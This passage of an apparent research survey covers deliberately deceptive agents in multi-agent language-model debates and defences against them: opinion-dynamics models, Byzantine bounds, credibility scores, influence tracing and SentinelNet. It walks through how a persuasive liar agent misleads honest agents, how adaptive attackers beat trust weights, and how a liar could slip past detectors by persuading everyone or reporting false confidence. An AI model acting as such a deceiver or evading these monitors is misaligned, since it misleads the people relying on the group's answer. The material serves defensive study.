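The evidence so far suggests that a confident, well-trained advocate does the most harm in a debate. The honest agents lost 43.5 points to the insider, while the largest drop from a hidden saboteur was 33 points. This ranking is tentative because the two studies used different models, tasks and voting methods. A blunt liar can still do serious damage when the honest agents are easy to persuade, as in the GPT-3.5 debates.

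An advocate is also easy to identify if someone can mark its answers. The insider argued for a wrong option on every question, so its own accuracy was zero. But it also persuaded other agents to answer wrongly, which makes it harder to tell apart from them by the end of a debate. Suppose one of four agents is the insider and honest agents are right 69% of the time before they read anything. Three wrong first answers in a row then raise the probability that an agent is the insider from 25% to 92%. Honest agents' final answers are right only 25.4% of the time, so three wrong final answers in a row raise the probability to just 44%. First answers are therefore much better evidence than final ones.

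A saboteur that defends poor options will also lose marks on questions with an answer key. An agent that only delays the group may lose none, but its effect is easy to measure. Token use, the amount of text that the models process, rose by between 15% and 83% across the tasks and arrangements that Xie and colleagues tested. Counting how much each agent writes, and how much extra discussion follows, might identify this saboteur more reliably than a personality score.

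## Mathematical models of a group with dishonest members

The debate experiments show that one persistent agent can pull honest ones towards a wrong answer, but each result holds for particular models and prompts. A mathematical model can separate quantities such as how firmly honest agents hold their first opinion and how much they attend to the liar, and predict the effect of changing one of them. Sociologists have models of this kind for persuasion, and computer scientists have worked out how many dishonest members a group can have and still agree.

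### Opinions as weighted averages

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and describes how people in a group change their minds. In each round, an agent mixes the opinion it started with, the opinion it holds now and the average opinion of its neighbours, the agents whose messages it reads:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i\, b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

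Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s starting opinion, $b_i(t)$ is its opinion after round $t$, and $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours. The other symbols are all numbers between 0 and 1:

- $\gamma_i$ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it keeps on its starting opinion.
- $\alpha_i$ is its peer resistance, the share of the remaining weight that it keeps on its current opinion.
- $w_{ij}$ is an influence weight, the share of its attention to neighbours that agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$. Each agent's influence weights add up to 1.

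The paper represents an opinion as a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. With only two answers, a single number is enough, where +1 means certainty in the right answer, −1 means certainty in the wrong one and 0 means no preference.

Suppose three honest agents start at +1 and an attacker stays at −1. Everyone reads everyone else, each honest agent gives the other three equal weight, and $\alpha$ is zero to keep the arithmetic short. The honest agents always share the same opinion $x$, which stops changing when

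$$x=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}x-\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

If the honest agents keep half their weight on their starting opinion, they settle at +0.5, which corresponds to a 75% probability for the right answer. If they keep only a fifth, they settle at about −0.14, on the wrong side, even though they outnumber the attacker three to one. In this second case their opinion falls gradually, to +0.47 after one round, then +0.18, +0.03 and −0.05, so a debate that stopped after three rounds would still return the right answer. Amayuelas and colleagues likewise found that extra rounds of debate didn't help.

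If the attacker's influence weight is $w$ instead of one third, the honest agents settle at

$$x=\frac{\gamma-(1-\gamma)w}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)w}.$$

The honest agents end on the right side only if $\gamma$ is greater than $(1-\gamma)w$. With $w$ at one third, they must keep more than a quarter of their weight on their starting opinion. If the attacker's weight is cut to one tenth, agents that keep a fifth of their weight on their starting opinion return to the right side, at about +0.43. But if honest agents have no stubbornness at all, $x$ is −1 for any positive $w$. Abedini and colleagues give the general result that one completely stubborn agent eventually converts every fully agreeable agent connected to it.

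The same equation shows why an agent's position in the network matters. The table gives the three honest agents' final opinions when the four agents form a star or a complete graph. In the star, the outer agents (leaves) read only the hub.

| Attacker's position | Half the weight on starting opinion | A fifth on starting opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0 | −0.60 |
| Complete graph | +0.50 | −0.14 |
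| Leaf of a star | Hub +0.60, leaves +0.80 | Hub +0.07, leaves +0.26 |

An attacker at the hub gets all of the leaves' attention because the leaves have no other neighbour. An attacker on a leaf can influence the other leaves only by first persuading the hub. Adding honest agents dilutes the influence of an attacker in a complete graph or on a leaf, provided that agents divide their attention equally, but it gives each leaf no extra protection against an attacker at the hub.

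### Fitting the model to language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the mathematical model on groups running on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. One agent's system prompt told it to defend a wrong answer as its own. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each of the five options. The agents never saw the equation. Abedini and colleagues fitted its parameters to the reported probabilities.

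The equation fit the data closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) between 0.85 and 0.98 across models and question sets. Parameters fitted to the rounds up to the seventh also predicted the last three rounds, with an $R^2$ between 0.77 and 0.97. However, opinions usually settle before the tenth round, so a forecast that repeated the seventh round would probably do well too. Comparing the two forecasts would show how much the equation adds.

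The fitted parameters aren't fixed traits of an agent, either. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the same equation to five-agent debates with no attacker and found that the parameters varied from question to question. Stubborn agents and agents whose first answers were more confident than the others' had the most influence. Competent agents also tended to have more influence, but Bause and colleagues warn that confidence doesn't always reflect competence. Their groups consistently ended in agreement. In the model, agents that start with different opinions agree completely only under special conditions, such as having little or no stubbornness, and agents with so little stubbornness are the easiest for a stubborn attacker to convert.

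#### Attackers at the hub

Abedini and colleagues measured the damage on questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present. Their attack success rate is the share of honest agents' answers to these questions that started right and ended wrong. In groups of six, it averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33% in a complete graph and 24% with the attacker on a leaf of a star, which is the order the mathematical model predicts. With no attacker, the rate still reached 14% for one language model, presumably because answers vary between runs.

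One conversation with the attacker on a leaf shows the mechanism. A user wanted to send a text message, and the available tools included "SMS_v2" and "petFood". All five honest agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, first chose "SMS_v2". The attacker claimed that "petFood" was the messaging tool's internal name. The hub switched to "petFood" after one round and the other four honest agents after two, and the group still recommended it unanimously at the end.

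#### Stubborn and persuasive honest agents

The honest agents' prompts also set how agreeable and how persuasive they were. Averaged over all models, question sets and topologies, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against highly agreeable agents and 32% against moderately agreeable ones. Raising the honest agents' persuasiveness from low to medium lowered the success rate from 44% to 37%.

The averages hide large differences between language models. In a complete graph of moderately persuasive agents, making Gemini 3 Flash less agreeable cut the rate from about 90% to 20%. The rate didn't fall at all for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model. GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse in complete graphs when less agreeable, the opposite of what the mathematical model predicts.

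A possible explanation is that an agreeable agent follows the majority instead of averaging. In a complete graph, each honest agent reads four honest colleagues and one attacker, so following the majority protects it. A leaf that reads only a lying hub has no majority to follow. In that position, highly agreeable gpt-oss-120b agents gave in over 90% of the time, compared with 15–31% for moderately agreeable ones. The averaging equation can't reproduce this difference because it always gives a lone dissenter some influence.

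#### Trust weights from observed performance

Stubborn agents are also slower to accept good corrections, so Abedini and colleagues tried lowering the attacker's influence weight instead. The system's owner graded each agent's first answers, given before it read anyone else's, against an answer key. The owner then attached a trust weight to every message and told the agents to rely mainly on other agents with high weights.

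There were two ways of setting the weights. With a warm-up, each agent first answered ten extra questions, and its weight was then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an accuracy of 80% gave a weight of 0.64. With sparse updates, every agent started with a weight of 0.5, and the owner adjusted the weights on a random fifth of the test questions. Under the update rule, the weight of an agent that is always wrong falls to zero after seven marked answers, which takes about 35 questions.

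The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three topologies. Abedini and colleagues designed the adaptive attacker to beat the warm-up.

| Model | No defence | Sparse updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
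| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The weights helped against the ordinary attacker in every case except MiniMax-M2.5 with sparse updates. Against the adaptive attacker, the fixed weights were much worse than no defence, because the agents were told to follow a score that later mistakes couldn't lower. Adding updates undid most of the harm, but for three of the five models the rate stayed higher than in an undefended group facing the ordinary attacker.

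Abedini and colleagues present these results as support for the prediction that a smaller influence weight protects the group. In their equations, though, that weight has no effect when the attacker is at the hub. GPT-5 mini's rate with a hub attacker was about 39% without a defence. With a defence, its average over three topologies was 2%, so its rate with a hub attacker can't have been higher than about 7%. The trust weights must therefore have done something else as well, most likely making the leaves keep their own answers when the hub's score was low, which corresponds to higher stubbornness or peer resistance in the model.

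The method also depends on a trusted owner with an answer key. Credibility scores, covered in the next section, are meant to estimate an agent's reliability from its past contributions.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists call a faulty member of a group Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different members different things. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) states the classical result that a method can guarantee agreement in a complete graph only if the group has at least $3f+1$ members, where $f$ is the number of faulty members. Exact agreement also takes at least $f+1$ rounds of messages.

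Three members can't reliably reach agreement if one of them lies. Suppose B tells A "yes", but C reports that B told it "no". A can't tell whether B sent two different messages or C is lying. With a fourth member, A has three versions of B's message: the one it received and a report from each of the other two. If B is honest, at most one version is false, so the majority is right. If B is the liar, the other members pass on its messages truthfully, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same conclusion.

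This bound applies to groups whose members must agree among themselves. Many of the systems described so far instead use a vote counter outside the group, and no agent can give it two different answers. A group of $2f+1$ members, which has an honest majority, is then enough, as long as every honest agent is right. The earlier majority-vote example shows how much accuracy a group loses when some honest agents are wrong.

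#### Honest members that are wrong

The Byzantine guarantee is about agreement, so it can hold even when the group agrees on a wrong answer. If all three honest agents in a group of four believe that 2,021 is prime, a method that meets the guarantee will make them agree that it is.

If a wrong answer from an honest agent is treated as another fault, the group soon has more faults than it can tolerate. Four agents can tolerate one fault. If one is a liar and the other three are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, at least one of the three errs on 49% of questions, which puts the group over its limit. A larger group helps if errors are independent. With 31 agents of the same accuracy, one of them replaced by a liar, the number of faults exceeds the limit of ten on only about 6% of questions. If the honest agents all fail on the same questions, however, a group of any size exceeds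 its limit on 20% of questions.

Bause and colleagues express the cost of shared errors in a formula. Let the group's opinion be a weighted average of its members' opinions, with weights $a_j$. Its expected squared error is then

$$L=\sum_j a_j r_j-D,$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s own expected error and $D$ measures how far the members' opinions are spread around the average. A group whose members all think alike has a $D$ of zero, so it does no better than its average member. Agreement among agents built on the same model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

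#### Honest members that change their minds

The classical methods also assume that an honest member follows fixed rules. Such a member counts a liar's message as one vote or one report, and no argument in the message can change how it counts the other messages. A language model may instead accept the argument and repeat it, which in effect adds another faulty member to the group.

Experiments confirm that the bound doesn't carry over to language-model agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* reports that these agents can fail to agree even well within the bound, where a reliable method exists. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. They tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the larger one reached valid agreement more often.

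Even with no attacker, their groups agreed less often as they grew from 4 to 16 agents. They agreed more readily when the prompt didn't mention possible attackers. Wiesmeier and colleagues saw a similar effect in their engineering experiments, where leaders that had been warned of bad advice ran out of turns more often.

Some multi-agent language-model systems have a leader that coordinates each round. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out that a series of malicious leaders can stall such a system repeatedly. Jo proposes instead that some agents answer at the same time while others independently score and rank the answers. This removes the leader, but the result depends on how well the evaluators recognise a good answer.

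### Confidence-weighted consensus

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report a method that reached the right answer with six Byzantine agents out of seven, where the classical bound allows two. Each agent has a confidence score $C_i$ and first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence:

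$$\mathcal{R}=\arg\max_r\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_r|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}_r}C_i$$

where $\mathcal{A}_r$ is the set of agents that support answer $r$. The number of supporters only breaks ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 therefore beats six with 0.90, which is how the method can survive such a high fault rate. By the same rule, a single wrong agent with the highest confidence beats six right ones.

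The experiments didn't test that case, because none of the Byzantine agents was trying to deceive. They were weaker models with the same helpful prompts as the honest agent. In one version, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the faulty agents and GPT-4o mini the honest one. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions in each test so that the stronger model would tend to be right and the weaker one wrong.

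The results depend heavily on where the confidence score comes from. When agents stated their own confidence, seven agents connected in a complete graph answered nine of ten school mathematics problems correctly. But the seven had averaged 70% before exchanging anything, so the supposedly faulty agents were right at least 65% of the time. On XSTest, a set of questions that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill someone in a video game, the same method got only three of ten right.

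The perfect scores come from a second version, which estimates confidence from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether an answer was right. Two versions of Llama 3 8B served as the strong and weak agents, and the system answered all ten questions correctly in every topology.

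Raising the number of weak agents from 6 to 14 made no difference. The weak agents were copies of one model with the same prompt and random seed, so the extra agents mostly added votes, which the rule ignores. Each test amounted to ten comparisons between a strong model's confidence and a weak one's. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, even on questions selected in this way.

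An operator can use this version only if it runs the agents' models itself and has marked answers to train the classifier. The weaker models' mistakes don't show whether the classifier would give a low score to a capable model that was lying on purpose, since a liar may know the right answer.

### What a consistent liar gives away

A liar's knowledge can be useful to the group. If an agent knows the answer to every yes/no question and always gives the opposite, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and always be right. For them, the liar is a better source than an honest agent that is right 80% of the time.

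More generally, suppose an agent's answers are right with probability $q$. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct and the agents' errors are independent, the best weight for its vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right:

$$v=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of about +1.39, and one that is right 20% of the time gets about −1.39, so their answers are equally informative. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The trust weights in the opinion model can't be negative, so they can remove a liar's influence but can't make use of the information in its answers.

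The next table covers the earlier group of five, in which four honest agents are each right 80% of the time. It gives the accuracy of an equal vote when the group keeps, removes or reverses the fifth agent's answer. If the group removes the answer, a coin flip settles any tie.

| Fifth agent | Keep | Remove | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer, always lies | 81.9% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| Knows 80% of answers, always lies | 85.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
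| Lies on a random half of questions | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Reversing the vote of the liar in the middle row only restores the accuracy of a group with no liar, because the liar is sometimes right by accident. If the agent lies on a random half of the questions, its answers are useless whether or not they are reversed, however much it knows.

Reversing an agent's vote is risky when the accusation against it may be false. If the group mistakenly reverses an honest agent's vote, its accuracy falls from 94.2% to 85.0%, which is twice the drop from removing that agent. Against a liar that knows 80% of the answers, reversal is better than removal only if the accused agent is more likely than not to be lying.

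A lie reveals less about the right answer when a question has more than two options. If a liar knows the answer to a four-option question and picks a wrong option at random, its answer rules out only that option, and a guess among the other three is right a third of the time. Guessing this way can still be more accurate than trusting the liars. In the Mixture-of-Agents tests by Wolf and colleagues, a system with six deceivers that argued against the right option scored 8.2%. Rejecting the system's answer and guessing among the other three options would have scored about 31%.

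Reversal also works only on answers that agents give before they talk to each other. Once a liar has persuaded an honest agent, reversing the liar's own vote does not correct that agent's wrong vote.

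## Scoring agents by the quality of their answers

Weighting votes by log odds requires knowing how often each agent is right. It might be possible to estimate this from a record of the agent's answers, but not from its role text. The trust weights in the opinion-dynamics experiments came from such a record and an answer key. Other methods score agents while the system runs, using marks, a judge's ratings or the agents' reactions to each other.

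### Credibility scores

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. For each question, their system takes five steps:

1. The agents answer, exchange messages if the topology allows it, and settle on final answers.
2. An aggregator combines these answers and gives more weight to agents with higher scores. It can be a language model that sees the scores, or a formula that picks the answer closest to the weighted average of all the answers.
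3. The joint answer receives a reward $r_t$ between −1 (misleading) and 1 (good).
4. The system estimates each agent's contribution $\text{CSc}^{(i)}$, meaning how much agent $i$ influenced the joint answer.
5. Each agent's credibility score $\text{CrS}^{(i)}$ goes up or down according to the reward and the contribution:

$$\text{CrS}^{(i)}_t=\text{CrS}^{(i)}_{t-1}\left(1+\eta\,\text{CSc}^{(i)}\,r_t\right)$$

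The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of each change. The agents never see their contribution scores, so they can't adjust their behaviour in response.

Suppose A, B and C are honest, D and E are liars, and $\eta$ is 0.1. On the first question, the liars persuade C and the system gives a wrong answer. A judge assigns 40% of the contribution to each liar and 20% to C. The reward is −1, so each liar's score falls to $0.5(1-0.1\times0.4)=0.48$ and C's falls to 0.49. On the second question, the three honest agents win and share the credit equally. The liars then mislead A on the third question and nobody on the fourth.

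| After question | Joint answer | A | B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| 2 | Right | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.506 | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.461 |
| 4 | Right | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.523 | 0.461 |

After four questions, the liars' share of the total weight has fallen only from 40% to 37%. If the pattern continued, a liar's weight would take about 21 questions to fall to half of an honest agent's. A higher learning rate would speed this up, but honest agents would also lose more weight for each mistake.

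The scores in the paper's examples don't quite follow the formula. In one example, the scores of two agents that contributed nothing to a wrong answer rose by about 2%, although the formula would leave them unchanged. Subtracting the average contribution, one fifth, from each agent's contribution before applying a learning rate of about 0.1 gives scores that fit the examples. Both versions produce almost the same ratios between agents' scores, so the difference hardly affects a weighted vote until scores reach their limit of 1.

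### Dividing the credit

For agents that answer separately, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's reward. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when it joins a group of the others:

$$\text{CSc}^{(i)}=\sum_{S\subseteq O\setminus\{o_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\Big[R\big(\Sigma(S\cup\{o_i\})\big)-R\big(\Sigma(S)\big)\Big]$$

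Here $O$ is the set of all $N$ answers, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $\Sigma(S)$ is the joint answer from a subset $S$, and $R$ is its reward.

Suppose a group of two honest agents with the right answer and one liar decides by majority vote. A right joint answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or an empty group 0. If the liar joins an empty group, the reward falls from 0 to −1. If it joins one honest agent, the reward falls from 1 to 0, and if it joins both, the reward stays at 1. The liar's contribution is the equally weighted average of these three changes, −2/3. Each honest agent's contribution is 5/6.

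When the joint answer is wrong, the update rule moves scores in the wrong direction if it uses these signed contributions. With two liars and one honest agent, each liar has a contribution of −5/6 and the honest agent has +2/3. As written, the rule multiplies these by the reward, $r_t = -1$, so the liars' scores rise and the honest agent's falls. Dropping $r_t$ from the update would fix this, because a Shapley value computed from rewards already has the correct sign.

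If the agents talk to each other, each subset needs a new conversation, and five agents have 31 non-empty subsets. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore ask a language-model judge to read the messages and divide the credit among the agents.

The judge's decisions in the two printed examples are hard to defend. In one, the right answer to a multiple-choice question was D, but the system answered C. The judge gave an agent that had answered C throughout an average share of the contribution, and its score stayed the same. The only agent to lose credibility had moved between several answers, including C, and ended on D. In the other example, the system again wrongly answered C, and the agent that had answered C throughout again kept its score.

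An operator with an answer key could avoid this step by marking each agent's first answer directly. Scoring contributions is more useful for open-ended tasks, where agents supply parts of an answer and have no separate answers to mark, but the operator then has to trust the judge more.

### When most agents lie

A group with more liars than honest agents can recover if the reward comes from outside the group. Suppose two honest agents are always right, three liars agree on a wrong answer, and the group decides by a vote weighted by each agent's score. The liars win at first. Each liar contributes a third of the group's wrong answer, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each loses 3.3% of its score every time they win. After 12 wrong answers, the two honest agents outweigh the three liars.

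If the system treated the majority's answer as correct, the reward for the same answers would be +1. The liars' scores would then rise by 3.3% each time, and the honest agents would never catch up. The update rule therefore can't overcome a lying majority by itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues say the reward can come from the correct answer, a human or a specialised language model, and each provides information the group doesn't have.

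The scoring can work with an imperfect judge. If the judge identifies wrong joint answers 80% of the time and its errors are random, the honest agents gain control after about 20 questions. At 60%, they need about 56. But a judge that accepts the liars' answers more often than it rejects them will raise the liars' scores, and asking more questions won't correct this.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of two honest agents and three liars, built on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini as the outside judge. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, adding credibility scores to the aggregator raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B teams with random communication links from 65.0% to 75.5%. They claim gains of 6 to 30 points for every model and benchmark, but the changes in their table range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

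Majority voting beat credibility scores on GSM8K, even though the liars outnumbered the honest agents. Some liars ended up giving the right answer, perhaps because honest agents had persuaded them. A team of five with three liars therefore doesn't always cast three wrong votes, which makes these tests easier than the example above.

On mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed near 31% whether the team had one liar or four, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the steady accuracy as evidence of stability, but guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%. With 100 questions, the number they used to compare aggregation methods, the standard error is about 4.6 points.

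#### A judge that can't mark the work

Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. The weaker judge misjudged contributions and sometimes returned only two numbers for a team of five agents.

On 50 programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, even though it received a reference solution and a set of test functions. A single Llama agent solved 32% of the tasks before communication. After communication, the team with credibility scores solved 16% or 12%, depending on the topology. Running the tests would probably have produced much better rewards than asking a language model to read them.

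Ebrahimi and colleagues also point out that if a judge is strong enough to mark the answers, it might be better to give the judge the task. Credibility scores make most sense when checking is easier than solving, as with code that has good tests, or when an operator can mark a sample of the answers and use the resulting scores on the rest.

### Tracing influence backwards

In *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for agents with unusual influence on the group's decision, which doesn't require an answer key. They represent the discussion as a graph with an edge for each message and a separate node for each agent in each round, so messages always run forward in time and the graph has no loops. A language model outside the group then compares each message with the recipient's next output. It scores the edge 1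 if the recipient accepted the message, −1 if the recipient contradicted it and 0 if the message had little effect.

The calculation starts from the last round. An agent gets 1 if its answer matches the group's decision and −1 if it doesn't. Working backwards, the score of node $i$ is

$$\text{Score}(C_i)=\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\text{Score}(C_j),$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the edge's score and $k_i$ is the number of agents that received the message. A node thus scores highly if it persuaded agents that ended up supporting the decision, or opposed agents that ended up against it. The method averages each agent's scores over the rounds. It then flags an agent if its average differs from the others' by a mean distance of at least $\epsilon$, which Wu and colleagues set to 1.5, and cuts off that agent's messages.

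Suppose five agents exchange messages once. A liar gives a wrong answer, and the four honest agents reject it and agree on the right one. In the last round, the liar scores −1 and the others score 1. The liar's first message contradicts all four honest agents, so its earlier node also scores −1. Each honest agent's earlier node scores 1, because the other three honest agents agreed with it and the liar disagreed. The liar's distance from the others is 2, and the method flags it.

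The next table extends this example to liars that persuade some of the honest agents. It also includes a group with no liar, in which one agent is right and the other four make the same error.

| Situation | Lone agent's average | Other agents' averages | Lone agent's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar persuades nobody | −1 | 1 | 2.0, flagged |
| Liar persuades two of four | 1 | 0 if persuaded, −1 if not | 1.5, flagged |
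| Liar persuades all four | 1 | 0 | 1.0, missed |
| Honest agent is right, four honest agents are wrong | −1 | 1 | 2.0, flagged |

The first and last rows have identical scores because the calculation never uses the right answer. In this small example, the method also misses the liar that does the most damage. Wu and colleagues expect a successful liar to stand out with a very high score, but here that happens only if some agents keep resisting it.

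In experiments on GPT-4o with questions from five MMLU subjects, the method identified the malicious agent in 90.7% of cases when all agents were equal and 93.3% when some agents reviewed the others' work. With equal agents, the attack lowered answer accuracy from 89% to 76%, and the defence raised it to 86%. With reviewers, the attack lowered accuracy from 88% to 79%, and the defence raised it to 87%. The defence added about 10% to the running time. A simpler version, which flagged the agent with the lowest average edge score and did no backward calculation, identified the malicious agent 6 to 8 percentage points less often.

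The results depend heavily on the threshold. At 1.3, the method detected 96% of attackers but also removed useful messages, so answer accuracy was 84%, compared with 87% at 1.5. At 1.7, it detected only 47% of attackers and accuracy was 82%. This sensitivity is plausible given the example above, where a liar that persuades half of the group falls exactly on the 1.5 threshold. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best in their experiments, and an operator with a different topology would probably have to adjust it.

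Detection fell to 81–82% and answer accuracy to 83–85% against adversaries that knew how the method worked. When the method missed the attacker, it often flagged an honest agent that the attacker had misled. Cutting off that agent can still protect the answer, but an operator looking for the altered prompt would check the wrong agent.

### SentinelNet's credit scores

In *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025), agents use a model to give every message a credit score during a debate. The model is a version of Qwen2.5-3B that Feng and Pan trained on more than 100,000 pairs of responses from simulated attacks. Each pair has a good response and a bad one, along with the question, a summary of the debate and a reference answer.

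The training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(R_{\text{good}}-R_{\text{bad}})\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(R_{\text{good}}-R_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where each $R$ is the score of a response, $\sigma$ converts a difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term teaches the model to rank good responses above bad ones. Feng and Pan say that the second keeps good responses in line with the reference answer. As written, however, it rewards the model for scoring the good response as far above the reference as possible.

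In each round, an agent that uses SentinelNet ranks the incoming messages by score and blacklists the $k$ agents with the lowest scores. It ignores those agents for the rest of the debate, although other agents can still read their messages. Unlike the credibility scores, SentinelNet doesn't need a long history or an answer key during the debate. It needs the key only for training, where Feng and Pan label examples by whether the answer was correct. The model therefore learns to recognise answers that resemble wrong ones, whether a liar or an honest but mistaken agent wrote them.

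Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest agents and three adversaries on six benchmarks. Detection accuracy was 86–92%. The system wrongly flagged 8–13% of honest agents and missed 9–14% of adversaries. These results are good, but they fall short of the "close to 100%" within two rounds that the abstract reports. Under persuasion attacks, answer accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third.

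The error rates imply that SentinelNet flagged about three agents in each group, which was also the number of adversaries. This match favours the method, because it always blacklists the $k$ lowest-scoring agents. In a group of eight honest agents, it would still exclude at least $k$ of them. A minimum score for staying in the debate would avoid this, but the same minimum would have to work for both easy and hard questions.

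### Signals without an answer key

The possible signals differ most in the scores they would give to an honest agent that is right when everyone else is wrong and to a liar that persuades the others.

| Signal | What it requires | Honest agent that is right alone | Persuasive liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked correctness | An answer key, tests or a human marker | Gains | Loses |
| Judge's rating | A judge that can assess the answer | Gains if the judge sees that it is right | Gains if it persuades the judge too |
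| Agreement with the majority | Only the answers | Loses | Gains |
| Stated confidence | A report from the agent | Depends on what it reports | Can report anything |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's output probabilities | Uncertain | Uncertain, and possibly high |

#### Agreement with the majority

Scoring agents by their agreement with the majority works well when most agents are usually right. In one example, five agents answer yes/no questions independently. Four are ordinary honest agents, and the fifth is either an expert that is right 95% of the time or a liar that is always wrong. The next table shows how often each kind of agent agrees with the majority.

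| Ordinary agents' accuracy | Ordinary agent | Expert | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 93% | 18% |
| 40% | 70% | 54% | 82% |

Agreement ranks the agents correctly on the easier questions, but the order reverses on questions that mislead most honest agents, where a system that weighted agents by agreement would give the liar the most weight. The last step of Wu and colleagues' method has the same weakness because it starts from agreement with the group's decision. Discussion can worsen this problem, since honest agents that accept the liar's answer raise the liar's agreement score.

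#### Stated confidence

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied systems in which agents report a confidence with each answer and the most confident one speaks next. Their main test used three gpt-oss-120b agents on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. The agents reported an average confidence of 79% but were right 52% of the time.

Overconfidence alone wouldn't prevent a system from ranking its agents correctly. Jiang and colleagues measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for gpt-oss-120b was 0.72, but much of this came from comparing answers to different questions, since agents tend to be less confident on hard problems. When Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers given by agents in the same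 round, as a system looking for a liar has to do, the corresponding figure was only 0.57.

Choosing the most confident agent gave a correct answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for choosing an agent at random and 49.6% for a majority vote. A method that always picked a correct answer when at least one agent had given one would have scored 54.9%. The agents were copies of one model and were usually all right or all wrong, so the choice of agent rarely affected the result.

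With Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC for predicting correctness from confidence was 0.54 in mathematics and 0.44 in biology. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Choosing the most confident agent was worse than choosing at random, by 5.6 points in mathematics and 11.2 points in biology.

Jiang and colleagues corrected gpt-oss-120b's confidence scores by comparing its past confidence with its past accuracy. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27.8 to 0.8 percentage points. After the correction, a score of 79% means the answer has about a 79% chance of being right, but the correction hardly changes which agent is the most confident, and the AUROC stayed at 0.72.

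In the main test, the agent that the system selected announced a different answer from the one in its private report 20.4% of the time. A system should therefore base an agent's credibility score on the answer that the other agents read. Otherwise, a liar could earn a good score with its private answers and send different ones to the group.

None of these agents was trying to deceive, so the tests show that stated confidence can be unreliable even when agents report it honestly. An agent assigned to lie also has a reason to report high confidence.

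#### Token probabilities

Language models write text in small units called tokens and assign each one a probability. These probabilities might be harder to fake than a stated confidence because the agent doesn't choose them as part of its message. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, tested whether token probabilities predict the quality of an argument. One GPT-4o mini agent argued for an essay's strengths and another criticised it. GPT-5 mini then rated the arguments for following instructions, justifying claims and using evidence.

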